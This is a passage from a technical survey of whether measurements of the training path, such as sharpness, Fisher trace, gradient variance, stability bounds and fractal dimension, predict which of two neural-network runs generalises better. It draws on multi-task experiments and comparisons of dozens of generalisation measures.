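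Andriushchenko and colleagues doubt that any single definition of sharpness works for all data. In a simplified network that computes a linear function, they show that one version of average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, while the worst-case version equals the largest absolute coefficient. The average version is useful when many of the true function's coefficients are zero, and the worst-case version when they are similar in size. Choosing between them requires knowledge about the true function, as in the opening two-weight example. Even with a suitable definition, the rank correlation in their experiment was about 0.8.

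### Training on one task or several

Mueller and colleagues tested all three measurements on multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. The tasks share most of the network, and each has its own small output layer. Ordinary multi-task training minimises the sum of the tasks' losses. Compared with training on one task alone, it can improve results on new data (positive transfer) or worsen them (negative transfer).

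The main experiments used five settings.

| Setting | Tasks | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Two halves of the dataset, with correct or shuffled labels on the second half | LeNet |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 tasks with five classes of image each | ResNet18 |
| CelebA | 40 yes-or-no questions about pictures of faces | ResNet18 |
| Cityscapes | Classifying the pixels of street scenes and estimating their depth | DeepLabV3, partly pre-trained |
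| GLUE | Eight language tasks | RoBERTa, pre-trained |

They chose the step size and batch size by validation performance, then trained each network with Adam from three random seeds. At every epoch they recorded the training loss and test performance on each task. They treated a difference between single-task and multi-task runs as significant if the ranges within two standard deviations of the averages didn't overlap. With only three seeds, those standard deviations are uncertain.

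When plotted at matched training loss, the curves for multi-task and single-task runs separated early in training and often stayed apart. Multi-task runs usually ended with a higher training loss, but if negative transfer had meant only that the network had not finished learning the task, the curves would have coincided. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap was visible at a training loss more than a thousand times the final value of about 0.0001. In some other settings, it appeared at losses more than a million times the final value.

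The direction of the accuracy gap depended on the other tasks. Training on the second half of Fashion-MNIST with correct labels improved accuracy on the first half, while training with shuffled labels reduced it. A complete explanation of transfer therefore has to account for both increases and decreases in accuracy at equal training loss.

### None of the measurements explained the direction

Mueller and colleagues asked whether positive transfer came with lower gradient variance, Fisher trace or sharpness, and negative transfer with higher values. On Fashion-MNIST, both multi-task runs had values similar to or better than the single-task run's on all three measurements, although one predicted new images better than the single-task run and the other predicted them worse.

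The following results are for the CIFAR-100 tasks with significant transfer. Each figure is the multi-task value minus the single-task value. (The original table calls gradient variance "coherence", although a higher value means less coherence.)

| Task | Test accuracy, points | Gradient variance | Fisher trace | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits and vegetables | −8.81 | +789.95 | +8.11 | +0.17 |
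| Outdoor scenes | −5.11 | +697.43 | −45.61 | +0.13 |
| Large carnivores | −3.39 | −0.26 | −212.92 | +0.04 |
| Medium mammals | −2.89 | +10.85 | +30.69 | +0.05 |
| Fish | +3.49 | +10.79 | +19.33 | +0.05 |
| Invertebrates | +3.53 | +1.42 | +19.80 | +0.07 |
| Large herbivores | +3.92 | +11.06 | +49.69 | +0.05 |

Sharpness rose for every task, including fruits and vegetables, where accuracy fell by 8.81 points, and fish, where accuracy rose by 3.49 points. Accuracy also fell on large carnivores, even though that task had the largest drop in Fisher trace, which should have helped. Some of the changes in Fisher trace and gradient variance were not significant.

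The sizes of the changes are slightly more encouraging than their signs. The two tasks that lost the most accuracy had the largest increases in both sharpness and gradient variance. Across all seven tasks, the correlation between the change in sharpness and the change in accuracy is about −0.72. That correlation depends entirely on those two tasks, though. Among the other five, larger increases in sharpness went with better accuracy. Large increases in sharpness and gradient variance might be a weak warning sign of severe negative transfer, but seven tasks selected for their large changes can't establish that.

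There is no such pattern in CelebA. Sharpness rose by similar amounts for recognising a double chin (0.33) and recognising blurry images (0.31), but performance improved by 5.30 on the first task and worsened by 2.73 on the second. In GLUE, two tasks improved, with sharpness falling for one and rising for the other.

### Optimisers designed for several tasks

Mueller and colleagues tested three of the many optimisers developed specifically for multi-task learning, choosing them to represent different approaches. MGDA changes each step so that training converges to a point where no task can improve without harming another. PCGrad changes the direction of each step to agree better with every task's gradient. GradNorm is designed to make the model learn the tasks at equal rates.

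Earlier studies had found that multitask optimisers don't consistently beat adding the tasks' gradients. The new experiments also showed no significant change in test performance on most tasks. For the tasks that did change, the researchers compared the change with sharpness, early Fisher trace, gradient variance and the lowest training loss in the run.

None of these measurements explained all of any optimiser's effects. On CIFAR-100, PCGrad significantly affected four tasks. It lowered sharpness and Fisher trace and raised the minimum training loss on all four, but it improved test performance on some and harmed it on others.

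This test is strict because a single exception makes a measurement fail. A measurement that was correct for most tasks could still help in choosing between runs, even if it did not explain how the optimiser worked. The PCGrad result counts against even this weaker use, since the measurements changed in the same way whether the task gained or lost.

### Gradient conflict

These optimisers address gradient conflict, where a change that helps one task harms another. A small step raises the loss on a task when the dot product of that task's gradient and the combined gradient is negative.

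To study the effect of conflict between tasks, Mueller and colleagues chose three target tasks from CIFAR-100 and trained each alongside random sets of other tasks, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks in total. They measured the cosine similarity between the target's gradient and the combined gradient, averaged over 200 batches at each epoch. Lower similarity was associated with higher sharpness, early Fisher trace and gradient variance, but had little or no correlation with test accuracy. When fish was the target, the set of tasks with the lowest similarity gave the best accuracy, even though all three measurements were worse than for the other sets.

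Conflict therefore moved every measurement in the direction that should predict worse results, but the results were not worse. This is more informative than comparing single-task with multi-task runs, because it shows that the measurements also fail to predict results among multi-task runs that share a target task.

However, the similarity also depends on the number of tasks. If K tasks have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, each gradient has a similarity of 1/√K to their sum. That is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for 20, although no task opposes any other. Adding tasks also adds training data, which can improve the shared part of the network. This benefit could partly offset any harm from conflict, and a plot of accuracy against similarity would then show little relationship.

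*CRLoMTL* (2026) adopts the usual view that conflicting gradients between tasks can slow or destabilise training and worsen performance. *PiKE* (2025) reports that such conflict is common in multi-task vision models and small language models but rare in large-scale language model training, where task gradients are mostly aligned or nearly orthogonal.

*MTV* (2026) trained a vision model on several objectives, including matching images to text and estimating depth. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of pairs of objectives was 0.14 to 0.27, and gradients conflicted in 16% to 24% of batches. Training on all the objectives together worked better than introducing them one at a time with the same amount of data, so joint training can succeed despite occasional conflict.

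*Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) found negative transfer where the gradients for different properties were nearly at right angles or conflicted slightly, and treats this as confirmation that conflict was the cause. But when two gradients are at right angles, a small step along one leaves the other property's loss unchanged to a first approximation, so such gradients can't directly explain the harm. The study's results give reason to suspect an imbalance in the data. With 800 examples of alloy hardness, the model explained 87% of the variance in hardness when it also trained on 5,000 examples of electrical resistivity, but only 67% when it also trained on 52,388.

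These results concern conflict between tasks. They neither confirm nor contradict the finding that gradient variance, Fisher trace and sharpness fail to explain transfer at matched training loss.

### How far the multi-task result extends

The single-task and multi-task runs had different objectives and training data. In the favourable Fashion-MNIST setting, the multi-task network trained on twice as many correctly labelled images. The extra images could improve its predictions regardless of its gradients and curvature on the first half. Two runs with the same data and objective don't have this difference, so a measurement that fails to explain transfer might still help to choose between them.

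The optimiser settings are another complication. Mueller and colleagues selected the step size and batch size by validation performance, so these may have differed between the runs they compared. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness follows the step size, so differences in step size could have hidden a relationship between sharpness and generalisation. All the runs also used Adam, whereas Smith and colleagues' theory concerns plain SGD.

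Averaging may also have removed useful detail. The results use the average sharpness and gradient variance over 20 checkpoints near the end of training, and the average of the 20 highest Fisher traces. Two runs can have the same average even if their values occurred in a different order or at different times. An appendix says these averages were taken within matched ranges of training loss, while the main text says they were taken over the last 20 checkpoints. The difference matters because gradient variance usually falls as training loss falls, and the multi-task runs tended to finish at a higher loss.

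The study also left many features of the trajectory untested, including α, Chatterjee and Zielinski's measure of coherence. In their example, α differs between two cases with the same training loss and gradient variance, so coherence might still predict transfer even though gradient variance failed to. Mueller and colleagues leave open whether some other aspect of optimisation could predict it.

The negative result is also compatible with the success of the Fisher penalty. When Jastrzębski and colleagues lowered the Fisher trace with the data and network fixed, test accuracy usually improved. When the tasks and data change too, their effects can outweigh that of the Fisher trace. Controlling a quantity during training can therefore help even if that quantity is a poor guide to which of two finished networks will do better.

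## Error bounds computed from the training path

Researchers can find out whether a measurement of the training path matters by using correlations and interventions, or by proving a limit on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training set. Some of these limits depend on the path, so they could differ between two runs that end at the same training loss.

### What a generalisation bound promises

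A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on new data and its error on the training set. When two models have equal training error, the one with the smaller gap also has the lower error on new data.

The simplest bounds count the functions a model can compute. If there are H of them and n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, every one of these functions satisfies

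error rate on new data − training error rate ≤ √((log H + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has at most 2^320,000 settings, so log H is about 221,800. With 50,000 training examples the limit is about 1.49, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

A tighter count still wouldn't help choose between two solutions. The limit covers every setting of the weights, so it must hold for the worst of them. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, those settings include the solution Liu and colleagues reached from memorised labels, which misclassified 44% of the test images. A valid limit must therefore be at least about 44 points, even for a run that generalises well.

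Bounds that account for the training procedure can be smaller because they needn't cover weights that training never reaches. But they are still upper bounds, so the run with the lower bound may not have the smaller gap. The same is true of the guarantee based on the marginal likelihood.

### Changing one training example

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) derives a bound from stability, which is how little replacing one training example changes the trained model.

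Comparing two models shows why stability limits the gap. The first trains on a dataset that includes an example z, so its loss on z is part of the training loss. The second trains with the same random choices, but with z replaced by another example from the same source, so z is new to it. On average, the gap equals the difference between the two models' losses on z. If no swap can change the expected loss on any example by more than ε, the average gap is at most ε.

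The next step is to track how far apart the two runs move. Suppose SGD uses one example at a time, with step size αₜ at step t, and the gradient on any single example has norm at most L.

1. Both runs start from the same weights, so the distance between them is zero.
2. With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both training sets contain. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and the step isn't too large, this can't move the runs further apart.
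3. With probability 1/n, the step uses the swapped example. Each run moves by at most αₜL, so the distance grows by at most 2αₜL.

After T steps, the expected distance is at most (2L/n) Σ αₜ. Moving the weights by a distance d changes the loss on any example by at most L × d, which gives

average gap ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of the step sizes)

Logistic regression has a convex loss, and L = 1 if no input vector is longer than 1. With 50,000 examples, a step size of 0.01 and ten passes through the data, SGD takes 500,000 steps. The step sizes add up to 5,000 and the bound is 0.2, compared with a loss of 0.69 for a model that gives both classes equal probability. After 100 passes the bound is 2, which is too large to be useful. More data doesn't lower the bound if the step size and number of passes stay the same, because the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of examples.

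A penalty on squared weights stops this growth, because each step on a shared example then brings the two runs closer together. With a penalty of strength γ, the bound is 2L²/(γn) however long training lasts. If L = 1 and γ = 0.01, the bound is 0.004 for n = 50,000 examples.

### Stability without convexity

The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so a step on a shared example can push the two runs apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore relied on the fact that SGD usually takes many steps before it meets the swapped example. If the step size at step t is at most c/t, the steps are already small by the time the runs begin to separate. For losses between 0 and 1, the limit then grows roughly in proportion to

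T^(βc / (βc + 1)) / n

where β is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the weights move. With 50,000 examples, 100 passes and c = L = 1, the full formula gives about 0.13 for β = 1 and about 29 for β = 10. The theorem also requires the steps to shrink very quickly. Over these 5 million steps, step sizes of 1/t add up to only about 16, while a constant step size of 0.01 adds up to 50,000.

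Hardt and colleagues also trained pairs of networks on image and text data, using the same random seed for both networks but changing one training example. The distance between their weights grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth. This distance and the gap between training and test error often rose together. When the changed example came at the start of training, the networks could separate much faster, especially on ImageNet, which supports the argument about late encounters. The measured distance is therefore more informative than the theoretical bound, but measuring it requires a second training run.

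Full-batch gradient descent uses every example in its first step, so the argument about late encounters doesn't apply to it. Hardt and colleagues could not prove that it is reasonably stable on non-convex losses. But Geiping and colleagues later trained ResNet18 this way, with clipping and a gradient penalty, and matched SGD's accuracy. So the lack of a good bound for a training method is not evidence that its solutions are bad. Hardt and colleagues also left open whether momentum makes SGD less stable. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) argues that SGD remains stable with momentum.

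### The same step sizes give the same bound

The stability bound depends on the step sizes, the number of examples, and constants that apply to all weights and all examples. *Learning Trajectories are Generalization Indicators* points out that two runs with the same step sizes and number of steps therefore get the same bound. The theorem also averages over training sets and random choices, so it doesn't show which seeds generalize better.

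The survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) summarises the result as a claim that any model trained with SGD for a reasonable time will have a small gap. But a training schedule long enough to memorise random labels is too long for the theorem to guarantee a small gap, even on correct labels. A network that memorises random labels has a large gap, so the bound must be large for any step sizes that allow memorisation. The bound is equally large for correct labels because its constants are the same.

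Hardt and colleagues suggested choosing between models by trying many settings and keeping the model that reaches the lowest training error most quickly. They acknowledged that justifying this would require a different kind of theorem, one showing that slow training leads to a large gap between training and test error. An upper limit on the gap that rises with training time still allows the gap to be small after slow training.

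Their measure of speed has one advantage over the sum of training losses. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves the sum of the step sizes unchanged, but in the two-weight example the smaller step size raised the sum of training losses without changing the solution.

Information-theoretic bounds have a similar weakness. They bound the gap using the mutual information between the training data and the final weights, which measures how much the weights reveal about the data. Researchers usually estimate it by adding up the information gained at each step, mostly for versions of SGD with added noise. According to *Learning Trajectories are Generalization Indicators*, a bound of this kind for ordinary SGD depends mainly on the gradient over the whole population, which a training log doesn't contain. Once assumptions remove that gradient, the bound depends on the path only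 through the step size multiplied by the square root of the number of steps.

### Adding up the gap one update at a time

To get more of the path into the bound, the same paper starts from its split of the final gap into one contribution per update. Let g be the average gradient on the training set, g* the average gradient over the whole population, and η the step size. For small steps, an update lowers the training loss by about η‖g‖² on average and the population loss by about η(g · g*). The gap therefore grows by

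η g · (g − g*)

If an update lowers the training loss by 0.010 and the population loss by 0.007, it adds 0.003 to the gap.

Since g* is unknown, the proof replaces each update with all possible updates of the same length, in any direction, and asks how well these could fit random plus and minus signs attached to the training examples. A set of updates that can fit random signs well can also fit the accidents of a particular training set. The result is

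average gap ≤ 2γ′V × C + a remainder that shrinks with the step size

C = Σₜ (fall in training loss at step t / √n) × √(1 + Γₜ / ‖gₜ‖²)

where Γ is the gradient variance. V depends on how much the gradients of different parts of the training set differ, and γ′ depends on how the population gradient compares with the training gradient.

The square root in C equals 1/√α, where α is the coherence measure of Chatterjee and Zielinski. A given fall in training loss therefore adds more to the bound when the gradients of individual examples are less aligned. Suppose two runs with 50,000 examples both reduce the training loss from 2.3 to 0.2. C is about 0.09 if α is 0.01 throughout the run, and about 0.19 if α is 0.0025 throughout. Unlike the stability bound, C can differ between two runs with the same step sizes.

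### An assumption that weakens near a perfect fit

The bound assumes that the population gradient is never more than a fixed multiple γ of the training gradient:

‖g*‖ ≤ γ‖g‖ at every step

This is reasonable early in training, when both gradients mostly reflect patterns that also hold for new data. Near a perfect fit, the training gradient approaches zero but the population gradient may not. In the two-weight example, sign descent approaches (5/3, 5/3), where the training gradient is zero. If the true weights are (2, 1), the gradient on the new input (0, 1) isn't zero at that point, so the ratio of the population gradient to the training gradient grows without limit.

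The researchers estimated this ratio using a second sample of images in place of the population. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the ratio stayed close to 1 early in training but rose once the training loss was small. They also proved a version of the bound that allows the population gradient to exceed the multiple by a constant late in training, but that constant, like γ, depends on data outside the training set.

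This matters for choosing between runs because they usually tie at a low training loss, where the assumption is weakest. Two such runs may have very different values of γ, and the worse solution may well have the larger γ. C could then be similar for both runs, and the difference between them would be in a factor that nobody can calculate from the training log.

In the main experiments, the researchers left out γ′ and V and compared C alone with the gap. They trained VGG13, an image network, on CIFAR-10, stopped each run once its training loss fell below 0.2, and averaged three runs for each setting. C and the gap both rose when more of the images had wrong labels, and both fell as the step size increased, as long as it remained small.

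The step-size result is more relevant to choosing between runs because the training data stayed the same. The runs also stopped at a fixed loss, so they were compared at nearly the same loss, and the differences in C must come mainly from gradient coherence along the path. But the averages don't show whether C can rank individual runs with the same step size, and the runs stopped before the stage where the assumption fails.

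Hardt and colleagues found the opposite effect, that halving the step size roughly halved the gap. They compared runs after the same number of epochs, when a run with smaller steps has usually fitted the training set less well, so the two results are probably compatible.

The paper reports complete bounds only for a small linear model with 100 training examples. The true gap was 1.49, the new bound was 3.62, and the stability bound was 4.04. Even in this simple case, the new bound was more than twice the true gap, so it could easily fail to reveal a moderate difference between two runs.

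### The shape of the path

Other bounds ignore the order of the steps and treat the weights a run visits as a set of points. The idea is to replace H, the number of functions the network can compute, with the number of noticeably different functions the run visits.

Fractal dimension describes how the number of balls needed to cover a set grows as the balls shrink. If covering the set takes about r^(−d) balls of radius r, the set has dimension d. A smooth curve has dimension 1, because halving the radius doubles the number of balls, and a flat surface has dimension 2. A jagged path can have a dimension between whole numbers.

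*Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2020) related this dimension to the gap, using a model of SGD in which the gradient noise occasionally causes very large jumps. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, dropped some of its assumptions about the path. For losses between 0 and B and large enough n, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every point on the path has

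gap ≤ 2B √(((d + 1) log²(nL²) + log(7M/δ)) / n)

where L is the most the loss can change per unit of distance and M, which is at least 1, limits how strongly the path can depend on the training data. With B = L = M = 1, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a path of dimension 3 has a limit of about 0.19 and a path of dimension 6 has a limit of about 0.26. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula.

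Birdal and colleagues estimate d with persistent homology, which tracks how the parts of a shape join up at different scales. If a ball grows around every point, the points merge into clusters as the balls touch. The distances at which clusters merge are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. For points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, the links have lengths 1 and 2.

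The method draws larger and larger samples of points from the path and measures how the total length of the links grows. If the total is proportional to (sample size)^m, the estimated dimension is 1/(1 − m). For points on a line segment, the total levels off, so m = 0 and the dimension is 1. For points spread over a square, the total grows as the square root of the sample size, so m = 1/2 and the dimension is 2.

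Birdal and colleagues report that this dimension correlates strongly with the gap for several optimisers. They also added the dimension to the training loss as a penalty, which raised test accuracy, most clearly with step sizes and batch sizes that usually give poor results.

Dupuis and colleagues later replaced the distance between weights with the average difference in loss over the training examples. Rescaling a network's weights without changing its function does not affect this new distance. But the distance between two solutions that fit every training example perfectly is zero, however much they differ on new inputs.

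### Where fractal dimension fails

*On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (Tan, García-Redondo et al., 2024) tested both kinds of distance on a grid of six step sizes and six batch sizes. For a seven-layer network on MNIST, the rank correlation with the gap was 0.78 using distances between weights and 0.88 using differences in loss. The correlation was stronger for the step size divided by the batch size (−0.98), which is known before training, and for the length of the final weight vector (−0.97).

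A high correlation over such a grid may only reflect the effect of step size on both the dimension and the gap. Tan and colleagues therefore fixed the batch size and removed the part of each quantity that the step size could predict. For a five-layer network on MNIST, the dimension based on weights then correlated clearly with the gap at only one of six batch sizes. The dimension based on losses did better for the seven-layer network, with a positive correlation at all six. On a house-price dataset, though, that correlation was often strongly negative, falling to −0.82 for the seven-layer network with the largest batches. Even the sign of the correlation is therefore unreliable in these results, which are the most relevant ones for choosing between runs with the same settings.

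Tan and colleagues also used Liu and colleagues' random-label start to produce bad solutions. For a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, these solutions had larger gaps than ordinary ones but lower dimensions, when their dimensions should have been higher. For AlexNet, another convolutional network, the bad solutions had higher dimensions, as expected. Tan and colleagues found no pattern that explains when the measure works. When they varied the width of a network on CIFAR-100, neither dimension followed the gap.

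These failures are consistent with the theorems, which also contain a term for the dependence between the path and the training data. Tan and colleagues suspect that this term is sometimes the larger part of the bound. That seems likely when a run starts from weights that have memorised labels, since those weights already depend on the training images.

### Measures for a finite number of steps

A real training run visits a finite number of points, and any finite set has a fractal dimension of zero. The earlier theorems therefore describe an idealised run that moves continuously or never ends. Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* by using the total length of the minimum spanning tree without estimating a dimension from it.

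They also use positive magnitude, a variant of magnitude. Magnitude can be thought of as the effective number of distinct points in a set. For two points at distance d, it is 2 / (1 + e^(−sd)), where s sets the scale, so it is close to 1 when the points almost coincide and close to 2 when they are far apart. Magnitude is the sum of weights given to the points, and positive magnitude sums only the positive weights.

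Andreeva and colleagues took networks that already fitted the training set well and trained them for another 5,000 steps, using six step sizes and six batch sizes. The table below gives Kendall rank correlations with the gap, using distances based on training losses. The last two rows are for networks that process graphs, and their inputs were images of digits converted into graphs.

| Network and data | Fractal dimension | Tree length | Positive magnitude |
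|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| GraphSage, MNIST | −0.35 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | −0.06 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The new measures did better in every row. When only the batch size varied, fractal dimension had a correlation of −0.67 with the gap for the first network, compared with 0.67 for both tree length and positive magnitude. But every comparison involves runs with different settings, so Tan and colleagues' objection about step size may apply here. The measurements also begin after the network has fitted the training set, so they describe only how a run moves around the solution it has already reached.

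The theorem provides less support for ranking runs than these correlations might suggest. For losses between 0 and B = 1, and distances based on those losses, the part of the bound that depends on the tree length E is

2 √(2 log(1 + 4√n × E) / n)

With 50,000 examples, doubling E from 10 to 20 raises this part from 0.038 to 0.040. Another part of the bound depends on I, the mutual information between the path and the training data:

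3 √((I + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

With δ = 0.05, this is 0.016 if I is zero and 0.67 if I is 5,000. A difference in I between two runs could therefore easily outweigh any difference in the shape of their paths. Andreeva and colleagues know of no method for estimating I.

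## Choosing between runs that score the same

Most of the correlations reported so far come from runs with different step sizes, batch sizes or architectures. Someone choosing between two trained networks needs to know whether a measurement still works when the runs share those settings, and whether it works better than scoring both networks on new examples.

### How to test a measurement

A fair test of a trajectory measurement has six steps:

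1. Fix the architecture and the training data.
2. Pick several training settings, such as two optimisers with three step sizes each, and train several random seeds with each setting.
3. Compare the runs at the same training loss.
4. Compute the measurement from the training data and the training record alone, having decided beforehand whether a high value should be good or bad.
5. Rank the runs by the measurement, both across settings and among seeds with the same setting.
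6. Rank them again by their error on a large test set, and compare the two rankings.

The comparison can use Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

Suppose a measurement ranks four runs A, B, C, D from best to worst, and their test errors are 5.0%, 5.4%, 5.3% and 5.9%. The measurement's ranking and the test-error ranking agree on five of the six pairs of runs and disagree on B and C, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, which is 5/6 here.

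Four runs are too few to show much. Of the 24 possible rankings, four have a τ of at least 0.67, so a random ranking does this well one time in six. Even 20 runs can miss a real relationship. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) calculates that a standard test on 20 runs detects a rank correlation of 0.6 only 80% of the time. (That figure is for Spearman's version.)

Matching the training loss matters because many measurements follow it closely. When the same paper compared optimisers at different final losses, its sharpness measures mostly reproduced the order of the training losses, with absolute correlations of 0.82 to 0.97.

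### A comparison of 40 measures

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the largest early test of this kind. They trained 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, using every combination of three options for seven settings: batch size, step size, optimiser, weight decay, depth, width and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Repeats and a second dataset of house numbers brought the total above 10,000. They stopped each run when its training loss reached about 0.01, and compared over 40 measures with the gap between test and training error.

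A measure can have a high τ across all the networks just by reflecting one influential setting. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that identified a network's depth and otherwise guessed would have a τ of 0.362. They therefore also computed τ within groups of networks that differed in only one setting, averaged the results for each setting, and then averaged over the seven settings. The depth measure would get only 0.11 on this second score, Ψ.

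They also tried to separate cause from correlation. More dropout might change a measure and thereby change the gap, or it might change each separately. For each pair of networks, they recorded which had the higher measure and which had the larger gap. They calculated how much information the first gives about the second when up to two of the settings are known, and kept the lowest result. A score of 0 means those settings can account for the whole association. If both orders are equally common, a measure that orders 57% of pairs correctly scores about 0.013, and one that orders 64% correctly scores about 0.054.

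The first four measures in this table need information from before the end of training. The others need only the final weights and the training data.

| Measure | τ, all networks | Ψ, one setting changed | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates to reach a loss of 0.1 | −0.264 | −0.279 | 0.013 |
| Updates from 0.1 to 0.01 | −0.088 | −0.016 | 0.003 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.013 |
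| Gradient variance after one epoch | 0.070 | 0.098 | 0.001 |
| Gradient variance at the end | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| Final training loss | 0.149 | 0.147 | 0.004 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |

A positive correlation means a higher value goes with a larger gap. Networks that took longer to reach a loss of 0.1 therefore tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what the training-speed conjecture predicts.

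The results for individual settings help explain this, because whether a slow start goes with a smaller gap depends on what caused it. The correlation was −0.861 when only dropout changed and −0.628 when only weight decay changed. Both slow down fitting and usually reduce the gap, so the slow start may be a side effect of helpful regularization. The correlation for batch size (−0.664) partly reflects the unit of measurement, since smaller batches use fewer examples per update. When only depth changed, the correlation was +0.440, so faster training went with a smaller gap, as in the architecture-search results.

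The speed at which the loss fell from 0.1 to 0.01 was almost uninformative. It did worse than the final training loss, which varied slightly between runs because the stopping rule used an estimate from a sample of batches. Gradient variance was much more useful at the end of training than after the first epoch, which favours measuring the finished network over recording how it trained.

The information score can't establish that a measure causes the gap. It holds at most two of the seven settings fixed, so the other five could still produce an association between the measure and the gap. It also assumes that settings affect the gap only through some measure. The comparisons are between networks with different settings, so they don't test whether any measure can rank networks that differ only in their seed.

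### Averages can hide failures

Ψ is an average, so a measure can score well even if it is always wrong in some cases. To find such cases, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) trained models with ten seeds for each of 1,000 combinations of step size, depth, width, dataset and training-set size, again stopping at a training loss of 0.01.

Here, an environment is a pair of combinations that differ in one setting. Each combination is run with ten seeds, giving 100 pairs of runs per environment, and the sign error is the fraction of those pairs that a measure puts in the wrong order. If a measure orders every pair correctly in nine of ten environments and every pair incorrectly in the other, its average sign error is 0.1, but its worst is 1.

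All 24 measures had a worst sign error of 1, meaning that each one ordered every pair wrongly in at least one environment. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and measures based on the size of the weights did best when the step size changed. Every measure failed in at least some environments when depth and width changed.

This standard is demanding for a practical choice. Someone who only compares step sizes for one network doesn't need a measure that also works for comparing depths, but they do need evidence from comparisons like their own, which a good average over other comparisons doesn't provide.

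The study is more informative about finished networks than about trajectories. Some of its measures use the distance from the starting weights, but none uses training speed or gradient variance. Dziugaite and colleagues suggest a future experiment that changes the path of SGD directly.

They also removed comparisons that were too noisy to judge. With 10,000 test images, their rule discards any pair of runs whose test errors differ by less than about two percentage points. Only 328 of 4,000 environments that varied the width remained. This makes the remaining comparisons more reliable, but it excludes most near-ties, such as two sensible runs that differ by half a percentage point.

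### Measures that change when the error doesn't

Later work has also found the opposite failure, where a measure differs greatly between networks that perform about equally well. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST and tracked the path norm, which combines the squared weights along every route through the network. With the smallest training sets, the path norm was around 100,000 for SGD with momentum and around 0.1 for Adam with the same step size. Reducing Adam's step size tenfold raised it to at least 100,000 but barely changed the test error.

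The path norm also kept changing after training accuracy reached 100%, slowly falling with SGD and rising with Adam. Zhang and Louis propose measuring how much a quantity varies among runs with nearly identical test error, then subtracting the variation due to random seeds. Path norms did badly on this measure, while parameter counts were stable. But stability isn't enough for choosing between runs, since two runs of the same network have the same number of parameters.

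A measurement of the training path can have the same problem. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) computes a certificate that tracks how instability builds up during training. Lower values should be better.

| Optimiser | Certificate | Test error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.000093 | 0.0604 |
| Full-batch gradient descent | 0.022 | 0.0604 |
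| Adam | 28.3 | 0.220 |

Adam correctly gets the worst certificate value of the three, but the values for two methods with the same test error differ by a factor of about 240. The paper presents this as a diagnostic, and the optimisers were not tuned to fit the data equally well, so this isn't a matched-loss comparison.

*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that storing the path may be unnecessary even where path measurements work. It proposes a measure based on the curvature of the loss. This measure correlated with the gap at least as strongly as a trajectory-based measure similar to the tree length of Andreeva and colleagues. In the paper's experiments on GPT-2, a small language model, ordinary sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap under AdamW, so choosing the flattest network would have tended to select one with a larger gap.

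Combining measures may help. Jiang and colleagues obtained Ψ scores of 0.360 and 0.398 for two combined measures. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) considers these scores too low for the measures to explain much, and instead tests sharpness and complexity as a pair of separate numbers.

### When held-out data is available

As a benchmark for judging these correlations, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true gaps after adding random noise to each. Ψ was 0.487 with noise of 2 percentage points and 0.256 with 5 points. For a network that misclassifies 20% of new images, these noise levels equal the sampling errors from testing on about 400 and 64 images, respectively.

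By this score, the best sharpness measure (0.516) therefore ranked networks about as well as a test on roughly 400 held-out images would, and final gradient variance (0.292) about as well as a test on somewhat more than 64. This comparison favors the measures. Across all 2,187 networks, the ranking with 2 points of noise had a τ of 0.714, compared with 0.484 for sharpness.

Testing two networks on the same images reduces the noise further, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison. If exactly one network is right on a fraction d of n images, the standard error of the difference between their error rates is approximately

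√(d / n)

The following table gives the approximate chance that the better network also has the better score on the held-out images, assuming that d is 8%.

| Held-out images | True difference of 2 points | True difference of 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 59% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 76% |

A measure with a τ of 0.516 also orders about 76% of pairs correctly, but collecting more data doesn't make its errors rarer. Held-out scores also don't depend on an assumption about why one solution is better than another.

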